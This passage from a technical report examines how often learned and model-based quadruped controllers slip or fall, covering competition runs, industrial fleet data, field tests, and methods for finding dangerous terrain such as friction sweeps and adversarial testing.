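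Both of the planner's networks judge terrain only from a map of heights, so the planner could keep a robot away from stairs, rails and narrow gaps, but not from a slippery patch on a level floor. If the robots crossed such patches in the final, they stayed upright mainly because of the controller and their moderate speed. The distances come with no count of slips, so it is unclear how often this happened.

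### Practice runs in mines and caves

The scored runs were a small part of the team's time underground. Tranzatto and colleagues list 86 days of field tests with walking and flying robots between 2018 and 2021, in mines, tunnels, bunkers and caves in four countries. In the last year, the team tested at least once a month and kept changing sites to avoid making the software too specialised. The tests led to several safety features used in the final, including recovery behaviours and a margin that kept planned paths away from drops, which the map often showed poorly.

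The list gives the number of days at each site but not the number of falls. In their acknowledgements, the researchers joke that no robots were harmed at the competition, though some may have been in the earlier field tests. Miki and colleagues report no falls in any deployment of their controller, including at underground sites with loose gravel, sand, dust and water. Both statements can be true, because the field tests also involved earlier controllers and flying robots. We could learn more about how the controllers improved from a count of falls over all those days than from the few hours of competition.

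### Can ANYmal's record be compared with Spot's?

At the first event in 2019, only two of the eleven teams relied mainly on legged robots, and neither did well. Two years later, the top six teams in the final all used quadrupeds. CERBERUS used ANYmal, and the other five used Boston Dynamics' Spot, which had a model-based walking controller at the time. The final looks like a natural experiment comparing learned and model-based walking.

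A team could reach the top score without a learned walking controller. Team CSIRO Data61 used Spots, tracked robots and drones and earned 23 points, as many as CERBERUS. CERBERUS won only because it had scored its last point earlier.

The competition scores are weak evidence of which robot walked more reliably, because teams earned points by finding objects and reporting their positions. For example, two of team CERBERUS's robots each found eight of the objects that scored, although ANYmal 1 walked 240 metres before an obstacle trapped it and ANYmal 2 walked 687 metres.

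The CERBERUS reports name the teams that used Spot but do not count their falls. Even with those counts, the comparison would be difficult because the robots differed in build, the teams used different planners and supervisors, and each robot took its own route through the course. A robot sent up every staircase may fall more often than one that avoids them, even if it walks better. A fair test would run both kinds of controller on the same robot over the same ground. Lee and colleagues did this with ANYmal in the forest and on the wet whiteboard. Their tests were small, but they are better evidence than the competition results that learning reduced falls.

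## What have industrial sites and outdoor routes shown?

A competition run lasts an hour, which is too short to show how often a robot falls in everyday work. Robots that patrol factories walk much further, but their makers publish distances and inspection counts more readily than falls. Researchers who take robots outdoors cover shorter routes but usually describe the ground in more detail.

### Hundreds of hours between falls

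The largest distance comes from Spot robots, which had walked over 250,000 kilometres worldwide, according to a 2024 Boston Dynamics post about reinforcement learning. They were adding nearly 40,000 kilometres every three months. Customers used them to inspect factories, clear out nuclear plants and patrol frozen open-pit mines in the Arctic.

In the same post, the company said that Spot had averaged "hundreds of hours" between falls with its previous controller. That controller was model-based rather than learned, so the figure is only a baseline for comparing learned controllers. Boston Dynamics does not say whether the average comes from customers' robots or its own test robots, or whether it includes time spent standing still.

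If Spot averaged 300 hours between falls and walked at one metre per second throughout, it covered about 1,080 kilometres between falls. If it walked only a third of the time, it covered 360 kilometres. Both distances are hundreds of times longer than the 1,738 metres that the four ANYmals walked in the underground final. On ground as easy as a factory's, almost any robot that falls this rarely would walk 1,738 metres without falling, so a competition cannot distinguish a good walking controller from an excellent one.

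A large fleet can have frequent falls even if each robot rarely falls. IEEE Spectrum's *Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics share their thoughts on falling bots* makes this point about the 1,100 Spots then in use, whose falls had become more frequent and more visible. The article is the closest thing to an outside account of Spot's falls, but it doesn't give a count. Boston Dynamics' product page *Spot* has since put the number of robots with customers at over 1,500. If 1,500 robots each walked for an hour a day and fell once every 300 hours of walking, the fleet would have five falls a day.

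Inspection robots also repeat their routes, so a large total distance does not mean a large variety of ground. In its review of 2022, Boston Dynamics reports that Spot walked 14,500 kilometres and that customers recorded missions covering about 545 kilometres. If the 545 kilometres are the combined length of the recorded routes, and Spot did all its walking on them, it walked each route about 27 times on average. By then the customer knows most of the difficult spots, and the remaining hazards are mainly changes, such as a pump that starts to leak overnight. A fall rate measured on familiar routes may therefore underestimate how often a robot falls in its first week at a new site.

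The 2022 figure is hard to reconcile with the later total. At the pace reported in 2024, the fleet would walk 14,500 kilometres in less than five weeks, so the two figures may cover different groups of robots.

### The wet edge of a container

Boston Dynamics explains why it turned to learning by describing a customer's plant where Spot has to cross, without tripping, the edge of a container that holds back liquid. The floor there may be wet or greasy.

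Boston Dynamics gives no dimensions, but simple mechanics shows why a slippery floor with an edge to step over is difficult. A robot can cross a slippery floor with short, quick steps that keep its legs close to vertical, but it needs a longer step to clear an edge. If the hip is 50 centimetres high and the foot lands 15 centimetres ahead of it, a leg that pushes along the line from foot to hip needs a friction coefficient of 0.3. The greased plate in the corridor example provides half of that. The robot could bring its body further over the foot before putting weight on it, but it would have to plan this before the foot touched the grease.

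Spot's older controller chose its steps by comparing many plans. It used model predictive control, which uses a model to predict the robot's motion over the next moments and compute the forces that give the best result. In less than a millisecond, the controller evaluated dozens of these predictions, each with its own pattern of steps that took into account the robot's state and surroundings, such as rough terrain or obstacles. A scoring function rated the results, and the robot followed the plan with the highest score. Comparing so many plans used a lot of computing power and energy. The scoring function was also hard to improve, because a change that prevented one kind of fall could make the robot perform worse in other situations.

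In version 4.0 of Spot's software, Boston Dynamics added a learned policy that steers the model-based controller. The policy chooses how to step, which is difficult to write down as rules, so the robot no longer has to run many predictions in parallel. The model-based controller still handles what it already did well. Boston Dynamics trained the policy in over a million simulations with random friction, stair dimensions and terrain roughness, and rewarded it for following navigation commands without falling or bumping the body into anything.

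Spot's hybrid controller differs from the learned controllers of Lee and colleagues and Miki and colleagues, whose networks set the joint targets directly. If a floor is more slippery than Spot's physical model allows for, the policy can choose a better step, but the model may still require more grip than the floor provides. Boston Dynamics acknowledges that the hybrid keeps most of the model's limitations, and the company is testing other designs for situations that violate the model's assumptions more severely.

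After trials in simulation and on a test fleet that runs day and night, the company concluded that Spot had become less likely to fall, "even on extremely slick or irregular surfaces". It says customers' robots have benefited too. However, the post gives no fall rate after the change, so readers cannot tell how much rarer falls became. In its reviews of 2024 and 2025, the company mentions better recovery from trips and slips and further work on reliability, again without a rate. All these figures and claims come from the company that sells the robot, and outsiders cannot check them without its logs.

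### What plants count instead of falls

ANYmal, the robot used in many of the experiments described so far, is also a commercial product. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum* reports that 200 are in use. Customers include the oil company BP and the steel manufacturer Outokumpu, whose robots patrol in wind, rain and snow. In *Meet ANYmal*, the manufacturer, ANYbotics, advertises the robot as safe on open grated stairs and able to work on wet and bumpy terrain. Inside Unmanned Systems' *From Robot to Colleague* quotes the company as saying that what it trains in simulation "now works in reality". To judge such claims, a buyer would need to know how many stairs the robots had climbed and how often they had fallen.

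The available figures are inspection counts. Industrial News reports more than 2,500 ANYmal inspections in two weeks of pilot projects at Outokumpu and two chemicals companies, W.R. Grace and DSM-Firmenich, or about 60 inspections per company per day. The robots reached a lot of equipment, but two weeks is a short time to measure falls. According to ANYbotics, a full battery lasts 90 minutes and a quick charge to 70% takes 100 minutes, so a robot that only walked and recharged could walk for about nine hours a day. With one robot per company, the three pilots could have included at most about 390 hours of walking. A controller that falls once in 300 hours has a 27% chance of completing 390 hours without falling, so even two weeks without a fall would not show that ANYmal had matched Spot's older controller.

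Customers' results also don't show how often the robots fall. Michelin's plant in Lexington created 72 work orders from Spot's data in six months, according to Boston Dynamics. Spot could have fallen on the way to a machine, got up and taken its readings without changing that number. Boston Dynamics says Spot can right itself after a fall, so staff may never notice a fall on a night patrol, and a count of human interventions would miss it too.

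People also keep these robots away from much of the ground that might make them fall. An operator can steer ANYbotics' ANYmal directly, give it a destination, or have it work through a predefined set of tasks on its own. For predefined tasks, people choose the places it visits in advance. ANYbotics says operators can take over remotely if something unusual happens. That can help a stuck robot, as it did in the underground final, but a slide lasts only a few tenths of a second, which is too short for a remote operator to react.

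The consequences of a fall depend on the site. National Grid, an energy company, tried Spot in a high-voltage area the size of a soccer field, which nobody can enter while it is in operation. A fall there cannot injure anyone, but the robot has to stay where it fell until the next shutdown. In a busy factory, someone can pick the robot up within minutes, but a person may also be standing next to it when it falls. This is why an older *Spot User Guide* tells people to stay at least two metres away.

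### A hike on the Etzel

Researchers' outdoor runs are much shorter than the distances that commercial fleets walk. In the best-known run, ANYmal walked a 2.2-kilometre hiking loop on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, using a perceptive learned controller developed by Miki and colleagues. The route had steep, wet rock, high steps and tree roots, and it climbed 120 metres in total. The robot reached the summit in 31 minutes, four minutes faster than the hikers' signpost time. It finished the loop in 78 minutes, two minutes slower than a hiking planner's estimate. Its average speed was about 0.47 metres per second, including stops.

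ANYmal did not fall, but it stopped for battery swaps and once because a shoe had come off a foot. Miki and colleagues write that the robot finished without human help, so they evidently did not count these stops as help. A lost shoe is a broken part rather than a functional insufficiency, but it can change the foot's grip on wet rock. On an unattended patrol, the robot would have had to continue without the shoe.

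Elhardt (2022), in *How robots learn to hike*, says the climb had no "falls or missteps". Miki and colleagues claim only that there were no falls or failures. They call the ground on the forest descent very slippery, so the robot's feet probably slipped there without anyone counting the slips.

One hike is also a small sample. By the same statistical rule as before, a robot that walks 2.2 kilometres without falling could still have a fall rate as high as about one per 730 metres. The researchers would have to repeat the hike about 230 times to collect 300 hours. The trail was much rougher than a factory floor, though, so an hour on it would expose more of the controller's weaknesses than an hour indoors.

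### A marathon on asphalt and fallen leaves

In November 2024, a 40-kilogram quadruped from the South Korean university KAIST completed a marathon in the city of Sangju. Lee, Youm and colleagues (2025) report in *RAIBO2* that the robot covered the 42.195 kilometres in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds on one battery charge. It ran under a blind learned controller and averaged 2.64 metres per second, more than five times ANYmal's average on the Etzel. Most of the course was asphalt, with some slippery stretches covered in fallen leaves.

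Lee, Youm and colleagues give the course's maximum slope as 18.4 degrees, but the website of the laboratory, KAIST RAILAB, gives it as 10 degrees. By the no-slip condition, a slope of 18.4 degrees needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.33, while a slope of 10 degrees needs only 0.18. Dry asphalt easily provides both, but a layer of wet leaves might provide only the lower value. The Korea Times (2024) reports 50-metre-high hills at 14 and 28 kilometres, so the robot reached the second after almost three hours of running.

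According to KAIST RAILAB, a team of three managed the robot in stretches of 10 kilometres, with one person steering, one filming and one dealing with the crowd. The robot's controller was blind, but the person steering could see the leaves and the other runners, and could slow the robot or steer it around them. The result therefore depended on both the robot and its operators.

A finishing time does not show whether the robot stumbled or fell on the way. Oddity Central's *Robot Dog Becomes First Robot to Complete a Full Marathon* reports that an earlier attempt at another marathon ended after 37 kilometres because the battery ran out. Some robots struggle on long courses even when the roads are paved. Many of the humanoids in the 2025 Beijing half-marathon had unnatural gaits or fell over, according to the engineering society ASME. However, two-legged robots have less support than four-legged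 ones.

Lee, Youm and colleagues measured slipping through the energy it uses. They calculated that when RAIBO2 runs at 3 metres per second, feet sliding under load use 8.8 watts, or 2.9% of the total, which is about 2.9 joules per metre travelled. If the friction coefficient is 0.7, sliding the robot's full weight takes a force of about 275 newtons, so the loss corresponds to roughly one centimetre of sliding per metre. Small slips are therefore part of normal running, which is one reason a controller cannot treat every sliding foot as an emergency.

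Their measurements also show that saving energy can reduce the margin against slipping. A robot that runs with straighter legs needs less joint torque and uses less power, but a leg that is almost fully stretched can do little to adjust the direction of its push, which makes slips harder to suppress. RAIBO2 ran stably at 3 metres per second with its legs at up to 86% of their full length and could not maintain a higher posture. Training that rewards efficiency will tend to produce such a posture. This suits a road race, but Lee, Youm and colleagues point out that stairs and mountain paths need different strategies.

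### Fast runs across a campus and through a forest

Another KAIST group has since tested a faster robot on rougher ground. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran their quadruped HOUND 1.1 kilometres across a campus with stairs, grass and ramps. It also covered 0.34 kilometres of forest with fallen trees, exposed roots and ground that was slippery or leaf-covered in places. The robot perceived the terrain with an onboard depth camera and lidar.

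HOUND's learned policy switches between a trot and a bound, in which the robot pushes off with its front legs and hind legs in turn. The gait depends on the terrain, the robot's motion and the commanded speed. When commanded to move at 2 metres per second, the robot trotted over an obstacle 17.5 centimetres high and bounded over one 44 centimetres high. On the campus, it trotted down one staircase at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second and bounded over another at a commanded speed of 4.3 metres per second.

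The choice of gait matters because neither trotting nor bounding works everywhere. Kang and colleagues compared the policy in simulation with versions that could only trot or only bound. They tested each on seven types of terrain at different speeds and scored its success rate, speed tracking and energy use from 0 to 1. The worst score was 0.711 for the version that could switch gaits, 0.028 for the one that could only trot and 0.137 for the one that could only bound. A robot can therefore fall because it uses a gait on the wrong terrain, even if that gait is reliable elsewhere.

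A faster robot also has less time and distance to correct a mistake. At 4.3 metres per second, a robot moves 43 centimetres in a tenth of a second. It needs at least 1.2 metres to stop with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and more than 3 metres with a coefficient of 0.3. On a leafy path, a running robot may cross a slippery patch before it starts to slow down, which helps if the patch is short and the path is straight, but not if the path bends.

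The impacts of hard landings often exceeded ten times the acceleration of gravity. They made the lidar's measurements unreliable and sometimes shut it down, until the researchers mounted it on a shock absorber. Slower robots rarely have this problem, but uneven ground can leave a fast robot unable to detect the next obstacle. In a separate test, one of HOUND's legs broke while it was walking. Although the policy's training had not included a broken leg, it changed the torques in that leg and kept the robot balanced.

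Kang and colleagues describe both outdoor runs as completed. A completed run shows that the robot can cross the terrain, but not how many attempts it took. The same applies to *MEVIUS2* (2026), which presents an open-source quadruped walking on grass, soil, a steep slope and stairs slippery after rain. Estimating how often such a robot falls requires a record of repeated attempts, including failures.

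### Large wheels on rocks and granite stairs

In *RAIWAY*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide a record of this kind for a robot of the same name. The robot weighs about 28 kilograms and balances on two legs, each with a 20-inch bicycle wheel at the end. Its learned controller is blind and infers how the wheels touch the ground from recent body readings.

On ground without large steps, the robot was fast and did not fall. It drove over a bed of stones 6 to 8 centimetres across and down a flight of 21 stairs, both at a commanded speed of 3 metres per second. It also went down a 40-degree slope at 2 metres per second. Descending a slope that steep without speeding up requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.84.

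On rocks up to 22 centimetres high, the top commanded speed was 1 metre per second, and the operator reduced it further in response to the terrain. As in the marathon, the controller was blind and a person watched the terrain ahead. On one of these rocky stretches, the researchers ran five trials of a 20-metre round trip. The robot covered 95% of the route on average and 75% in its worst trial, so it must have completed the other four. An otherwise similar controller without the contact information averaged 39%.

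The most informative failures happened on stairs. Indoors, RAIWAY climbed a wooden step 16 centimetres high in all 20 trials. Outdoors, it went up and down a 20-step staircase with 14-centimetre risers 11 times in a row. But on a granite staircase with ten 15-centimetre steps, it reached the top in only 3 of 10 trials. Both wheels slipped repeatedly, and the robot pitched forward and toppled.

The granite steps were lower than the wooden one, so height alone cannot explain the failures. Nam and colleagues attribute them to the shape of the edge. The tyre tread can catch on the sharp corner of a wooden step but cannot grip rounded, uneven granite. Their simulator models neither these edges nor the tread's grip, so the policy could not learn the difference. In the standard's terms, the rounded edge is the triggering condition, which a test that recorded only step height would have missed.

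The researchers report a success rate of 85.4% per step on the granite, which, with seven failures, means 41 successful steps out of 48. Thirty of those 41 were in the three complete climbs, so the seven failed climbs got past only 11 steps in total, an average of fewer than two each. If every step had been equally risky, the failed climbs would have got about twice as far on average. The start of the staircase may therefore have been harder than the rest, perhaps because the robot had not yet settled into a steady gait, though seven falls are too few to be sure.

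RAIWAY also fell because its tyres bounced more than the simulated ones. Nam and colleagues measured a coefficient of restitution (rebound speed divided by impact speed) of about 0.61 for the tyres but trained the robot with values of only 0.2 to 0.3. Bounce height is proportional to the square of this coefficient, so a wheel dropped from 20 centimetres would rebound about 7 centimetres in reality and less than 2 in the simulator. After hard landings, the robot sometimes shook. The shaking usually died out in successful runs, but in some trials it continued until the robot fell.

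The researchers knew about the difference, but when they trained with larger values, the policy became too cautious. Like the biped that learned to walk on its knees, RAIWAY shows that engineers cannot widen every training range to include the real value. They may have to leave a known condition out of training and accept the resulting falls.

### The deployments side by side

The table includes these deployments and adds ANYmal's walks on artificial lunar soil in 2025, which Fuhrer and colleagues describe. The entries are not a ranking, because the robots, the ground and the counting methods differ. In many of these deployments, people chose the ground or limited the speed, so a low number of falls partly reflects their judgement. A dash means there is no figure or detail to report.

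| Deployment | Distance or amount | Surface | Speed (m/s) | Who chose the route or speed | Falls, slips and interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fleet up to 2024, Boston Dynamics | Over 250,000 km | Factories, nuclear sites, frozen mines | – | Customers | Hundreds of hours between falls with the older controller |
| Spot with the hybrid controller, Boston Dynamics | – | Similar sites | – | Customers | "Less likely to fall", no rate |
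| ANYmal at three companies, Industrial News | Over 2,500 inspections in two weeks | Industrial plants | – | – | – |
| ANYmal on the Etzel, 2022, Miki and colleagues | 2.2 km in 78 minutes | Wet rock, roots, slippery forest path | 0.47 on average | Researchers, on a hiking trail | No falls; stops for a detached shoe and battery swaps |
| RAIBO2 marathon, 2024, Lee, Youm and colleagues | 42.195 km in 4 h 20 min | Asphalt, partly under leaves | 2.64 on average | Race organisers; people steered | Finished; falls – |
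| ANYmal on artificial lunar soil, 2025 | 11 walks of 20 to 100 m | Mostly flat, loose soil | Up to 0.6 | – | All walks completed |
| HOUND on campus, 2026, Kang and colleagues | 1.1 km | Stairs, grass, ramps | 1 to 4.3 commanded on stairs | – | Completed; falls – |
| HOUND in the forest, 2026, Kang and colleagues | 0.34 km | Logs, roots, slippery leaves | – | – | Completed; falls – |
| RAIWAY on gravel, 2026, Nam and colleagues | – | Stones of 6 to 8 cm | 3.0 commanded | – | No falls |
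| RAIWAY on rocks, 2026, Nam and colleagues | Five round trips of 20 m | Rocks up to 22 cm high | Up to 1.0 commanded | Operator reduced the speed in outdoor runs | 4 of 5 completed |
| RAIWAY on 14 cm stairs, 2026, Nam and colleagues | 11 round trips of 20 steps | Outdoor staircase | 0.28 on average going up | – | All completed |
| RAIWAY on 15 cm stairs, 2026, Nam and colleagues | 10 attempts at 10 steps | Granite with rounded edges | 0.42 in successful climbs | – | 3 of 10 completed; wheels slipped and the robot toppled |

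## How can dangerous ground be found by testing, and how much testing is enough?

Nam and colleagues discovered the danger of rounded granite edges when their robot fell on them. To find such conditions before customers do, a team can make one quantity worse until the robot fails, use software to search for the worst case, build obstacles of increasing difficulty, or keep a fleet of robots walking until something goes wrong. In ISO's terms, each method turns unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones.

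### Lowering the friction until the robot fails

The simplest search changes one quantity and keeps the rest constant. For a friction sweep in simulation, an engineer chooses a terrain, a speed and a payload, and starts with a high friction coefficient (μ), such as 1.0. The robot walks the course several times. If it succeeds often enough, the engineer lowers μ by 0.1 and repeats until the robot fails too often. The last value it passed is its limit on that course. Boston Dynamics uses friction sweeps to find the slipperiest ground that Spot can cross reliably. The company also tests new policies in hundreds of other scenarios to check that they have not become worse.

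RoboGauge, the test suite by Wu and colleagues, searches for the hardest level a policy can pass on each terrain except flat ground, at each of nine friction values. It uses a binary search, starting at a middle level and moving up after a pass or down after a failure, so it tests at most four levels instead of ten. The policy passes a level if more than 80% of five runs reach the goal, which means all five must succeed. A policy that fails one run in five on average would still pass about a third of the time, so the reported limit can be too high by luck.

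Some failures in a sweep would happen with any policy. RoboGauge's steepest slope is 29.7 degrees, which requires a μ of at least 0.57 under the no-slip condition, so no controller can climb it steadily when μ is 0.5 or below.

A real floor's friction is hard to lower in steps of 0.1. Testers can more easily raise the friction the robot needs by tilting the surface, as Dettmar and Roennau did with their roof, or by commanding harder stops.

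A binary search also assumes that a robot which passes a hard test would pass every easier one. Weng, Castillo and colleagues at Ohio State University found exceptions in simulated two-legged robots (*On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, 2022). Under regular pushes of the same strength, one robot survived at least 100 trials each of walking backwards at 0.2 metres per second, stepping on the spot, and walking forwards at 0.4 metres per second, but it fell in two of five trials when walking forwards at 0.2 metres per second.

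In another test, the commanded speed switched back and forth between a low and a high value. One learned controller fell at intermediate switching frequencies. It coped with slow switching because it had time to follow each command, and with fast switching because it hardly reacted. The researchers compare the test with the US test for electronic stability control in cars, in which the steering swings from side to side. A search that tries only widely spaced values can miss a dangerous range like this one.

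### Training an adversary to make the robot fall

A sweep requires someone to guess which quantity matters. An adversary is a second neural network that learns by trial and error how to make the robot's controller fail. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries against two controllers for ANYmal in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*.

The researchers first decided what the adversary could change, and kept the limits realistic. Against Miki and colleagues' perceptive controller, the adversary could command speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second in any direction, falsify the robot's estimated orientation by up to three degrees, and push on the feet with up to 15 newtons to imitate stumbles and slips. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 20 milliseconds.

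The adversary then practised in simulation. At each time step it received the same readings as the controller, chose a disturbance and earned the reward

reward = −1 (as long as the robot has not failed) + a × tilt + b × shaking + c × excess torque

where a, b and c are constants. The adversary loses a point for every step that the robot survives, so it does best by causing a fall quickly. The other terms reward it for near misses, which gives it something to learn from before the first fall. When the researchers instead rewarded the adversary for lowering the controller's own score, it made the robot follow commands badly but did not make it fall.

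A simple blind controller walked on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while the simulator pushed the body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The trained adversary, with the same force limit, made the robot fall every time. Random pushes evidently very rarely come in the sequence needed to make the robot fall.

Shi and colleagues also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack this controller by joystick. Each had five minutes, and only three made the robot fall. The quickest took four seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary with similar restrictions. Five minutes of manual testing by experts is therefore a poor substitute for an adversarial search.

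Miki and colleagues' controller had walked 1,700 metres underground without a fall, but the adversary could make it fall on flat ground using only misleading commands and errors in its orientation estimate. The attack also worked on the real robot, which the researchers stopped before it hit the floor. When they limited the orientation error to two degrees, the robot stayed up. Motion capture showed that ANYmal's real estimation error reached almost three degrees on an ordinary indoor floor, so errors above that limit do occur. Adversarial testing can show how small a disturbance is enough to cause a fall, but it doesn't measure how often falls will happen, because the particular sequence it finds may be very unlikely.

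The adversary imitated some effects of difficult ground without changing the ground itself, so an engineer still has to work out which floor could produce the same slips and estimation errors. When the researchers disturbed the robot on a wet whiteboard, the original controller quickly lost its balance, but a version retrained against the adversary coped better. This is some evidence that the effects the adversary imitated are connected to those of real slippery ground.

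An adversary may also miss some weaknesses. Each training run tends to settle on one strategy, so the researchers changed the reward to find others, such as making the body hit a leg. They did not let the adversary alter the 208 terrain heights that the controller receives, which might be another weak point. The method also defeated a model-based controller in simulation, so it isn't limited to learned ones.

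### Searching for the worst terrain

Software can search terrain shapes in a similar way. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) builds each simulated terrain from eight bumps or hollows. Eight numbers describe the position, width, height and steepness of each bump or hollow, so 64 numbers describe a whole terrain. The robot tries to cross every terrain 20 times from slightly different starting states.

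The researchers' software sorts terrains by the mix of problems they cause, such as stumbles, hard impacts, collisions and errors in speed or turning. This keeps the search varied, since looking only for the single worst terrain would return many versions of the same hazard. For each mix, the software stores the hardest terrain found so far while generating new candidates. It gives priority to terrains on which the robot fails in the same way each time, because a test that depends on luck is hard to repeat.

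For a simulated ANYmal, the search produced 1,129 terrains. A controller that completed 97.1% of runs on hand-made stairs, slopes and obstacles completed 86.5% on random terrains with exaggerated heights and only 59.8% on the generated terrains. The search also revealed that a controller for the biped Cassie always drifted to one side on a narrow platform, but only at a particular width, so a tester who tried one wide and one very narrow platform might have missed the problem.

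These percentages count only collisions of the robot's body as failures, so a robot that stood stuck against an obstacle until time ran out could count as a success. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues warn that some terrains may be impossible to cross or unrealistic. Their search did not vary friction or stiffness, so it could find dangerous edges but not slippery surfaces.

Training on some of the generated terrains raised success on the others to 91.4%, but the retrained controller may have new weaknesses, so the search has to start again. *FCTS* (2026) automates this cycle by generating new training terrain from the current controller's failures.

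Theory also limits how far a team can reuse old test cases. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing of Robots* that if testers know nothing about a robot, no way of choosing among the same set of scenarios finds failures faster on average than any other. That average covers every conceivable robot, including those that fall only on dry concrete. Real testers know something about physics, so they have reason to try ice first. But scenarios that are hard for one controller may be easy for another, so those in which earlier robots fell are not necessarily the hardest test for a new policy.

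### Graded obstacles and standard tests

Laboratories can compare robots by testing them on physical obstacles with fixed dimensions. The US standards institute NIST developed test lanes for rescue robots that others can rebuild, with ramps, hurdles and fields of uneven wooden blocks. The robot crosses the same obstacle repeatedly, and the testers then make the obstacle steeper, higher or narrower until the robot fails too often.

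In *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants* (2025), Crowley, Cole and colleagues borrowed graded obstacles from research on how babies learn to walk. They tested a simulated Cassie robot on slopes of up to 90 degrees, drops of up to 1.5 metres, gaps of up to one metre, and bridges between one metre and two centimetres wide. For each obstacle, they ran 50 trials at each of 101 difficulty levels, a total of 5,050. Running that many on a physical course would take about 84 hours per obstacle at one trial a minute.

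Such a test gives a curve of success against difficulty, which shows whether a controller fails suddenly or gradually. It can also show whether the robot prepares for an obstacle. Before a drop, most of the perceptive controllers placed the last step about 8 centimetres from the edge instead of 15, which shortens the step down, but they hardly slowed the robot.

The controllers did best on an obstacle when they had trained on nothing else. They needed only 20,000 training rounds, compared with 110,000 for controllers trained on several terrains. On bridges, all the other controllers succeeded in less than 78% of trials, even at the widest setting. A manufacturer that knows the dimensions of a standard lane could train a policy for it, and the score would then be a poor guide to performance on other ground. Testers can reduce this problem by changing the dimensions without announcing them.

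Benchmarks also need a common definition of failure. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) applies the same basic rule to five simulated quadrupeds. A robot counts as fallen if its trunk drops below 60% of its standing height or tilts too far. To succeed, it must also end up at least a certain distance from its starting point, and that distance depends on the robot's size. A robot that gets stuck near the start fails even if it stays upright.

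*The Neverwhere Visual Parkour Benchmark Suite* (2026) rebuilds real places in simulation, including indoor and outdoor staircases of different heights and materials. It compares one policy's simulated and real-world results, with ten trials per scene. Its stair routes go up, so they don't test descent, which is more dangerous.

*Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng et al., 2023) proposes a standard machine for testing how robots respond to pushes. It describes first trials in which a pneumatic ram struck the humanoid robot Digit under three different controllers. A similar standard for slippery floors would have to specify the floor's friction, how fast the robot moves onto it and how far a foot must slide to count as a slip.

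### Why a robot can fail on wet stairs after passing on wet floors and dry stairs

Suppose a robot's gait needs a friction coefficient of 0.2 on a level floor. On stairs, its three-centimetre ball feet sometimes overhang an edge by one centimetre, which raises the required coefficient to 0.35. The dry surfaces provide 0.8 and the wet ones 0.25.

| Test | Friction needed | Friction available | Result |
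|---|---|---|---|
| Wet level floor | 0.20 | 0.25 | Holds |
| Dry stairs | 0.35 | 0.80 | Holds |
| Wet stairs | 0.35 | 0.25 | Slips |

Water lowers the available friction and the edge raises the friction needed. The robot has enough margin for either change alone, but not for both together. The same can happen with a payload on a slope, or with a map error at high speed.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked Miki and colleagues' controller. Within the limits they had set, no adversary could make the robot fall with misleading commands, orientation errors or pushes alone, but combining any two of them was enough. Testing each disturbance separately would have missed these failures.

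One way to find dangerous ground is to test each combination of terrain and speed on a grid. In *CADENCE* (2026), a simulated quadruped crosses ground with 26, 38 or 49% of its surface missing, at 0.10 or 0.20 metres per second. Each of the six combinations has 100 trials, and every controller faces the same ground, so none can do better by getting easier terrain.

But grids quickly become too large. Ten values each of friction, step height, speed, slope and payload make 100,000 combinations. Running each combination once for ten seconds would take one robot almost 12 days, and one run isn't enough to estimate how often the robot falls. Simulators can run thousands of robots at once, but each added condition with ten values still makes the grid ten times as large.

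Weng and colleagues reduce the testing effort by searching for a region of conditions in which the robot is probably safe. Their software starts with a wide region, defined by conditions such as speed, speed change and slope, and runs the robot from randomly chosen points within it. After a fall, it removes the conditions that led to the fall and tests more points nearby. It stops after a long series of runs in which the robot neither falls nor leaves the remaining region. In three of their test cases with Digit, this took 619 runs on average.

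The result is a map of safe regions instead of a single score. Two of the controllers had safe regions of similar size, but one was weak in sudden acceleration and the other in sudden braking. An operator whose robot often has to stop for people would need to know which controller was weak in braking. The tests did not include friction as a condition. The paper notes that a simulator could control it, but that the number of points to test grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

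A method common in software testing needs fewer runs because it covers every pair of values instead of every combination. Ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but 15 well-chosen runs can include every pair at least once. These runs would catch a failure on wet stairs if the robot fails there reliably. They could miss a fall that happens only on wet stairs with a heavy payload. Testers also have to include transitions, such as the step from dry concrete onto grease, as separate conditions.

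### A fleet that walks all day

All these methods depend on what the testers thought to vary. A fleet of real robots can also find conditions that nobody had listed. Boston Dynamics keeps an internal "robustness fleet" of Spots running day and night for more than 2,000 total hours a week, equivalent to at least 12 robots operating without a break. The Spots walk indoors and outdoors, on various stairs and floor materials, and in simulated weather.

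A new policy must first pass the company's simulated tests, including the friction sweep. It then runs on the fleet, and engineers review the uploaded logs. When a robot falls or has trouble moving, the engineers try to recreate the event in a simulator. If they succeed, they add it to the training or evaluation scenarios. They retrain the policy and test it again, and release it to customers after thousands of hours in simulation and on robots.

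Engineers can use a fall for retraining only if the simulator can reproduce it. A fall on a smooth, wet step is fairly easy to recreate by lowering the friction, but a fall caused by a rounded granite edge or a loose slab may not happen in a simulator that has only sharp edges and rigid ground. Suppose a fleet of robots falls ten times a week and the engineers can reproduce seven of those falls. If retraining prevents all seven, the total drops by 70%, but the remaining three falls have causes that the simulator cannot represent.

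Better simulators can shift this boundary. *GenTe* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds sinking soil and water resistance to simulated terrain for two-legged robots. But the company would still have to record enough about the real ground to rebuild it in simulation.

A team also has to choose whether to use a recreated fall for training or evaluation. Once a policy has trained on a staircase, passing a test on that staircase no longer shows that it can handle similar ones. The team can reserve some falls for evaluation, but this leaves fewer for the policy to learn from.

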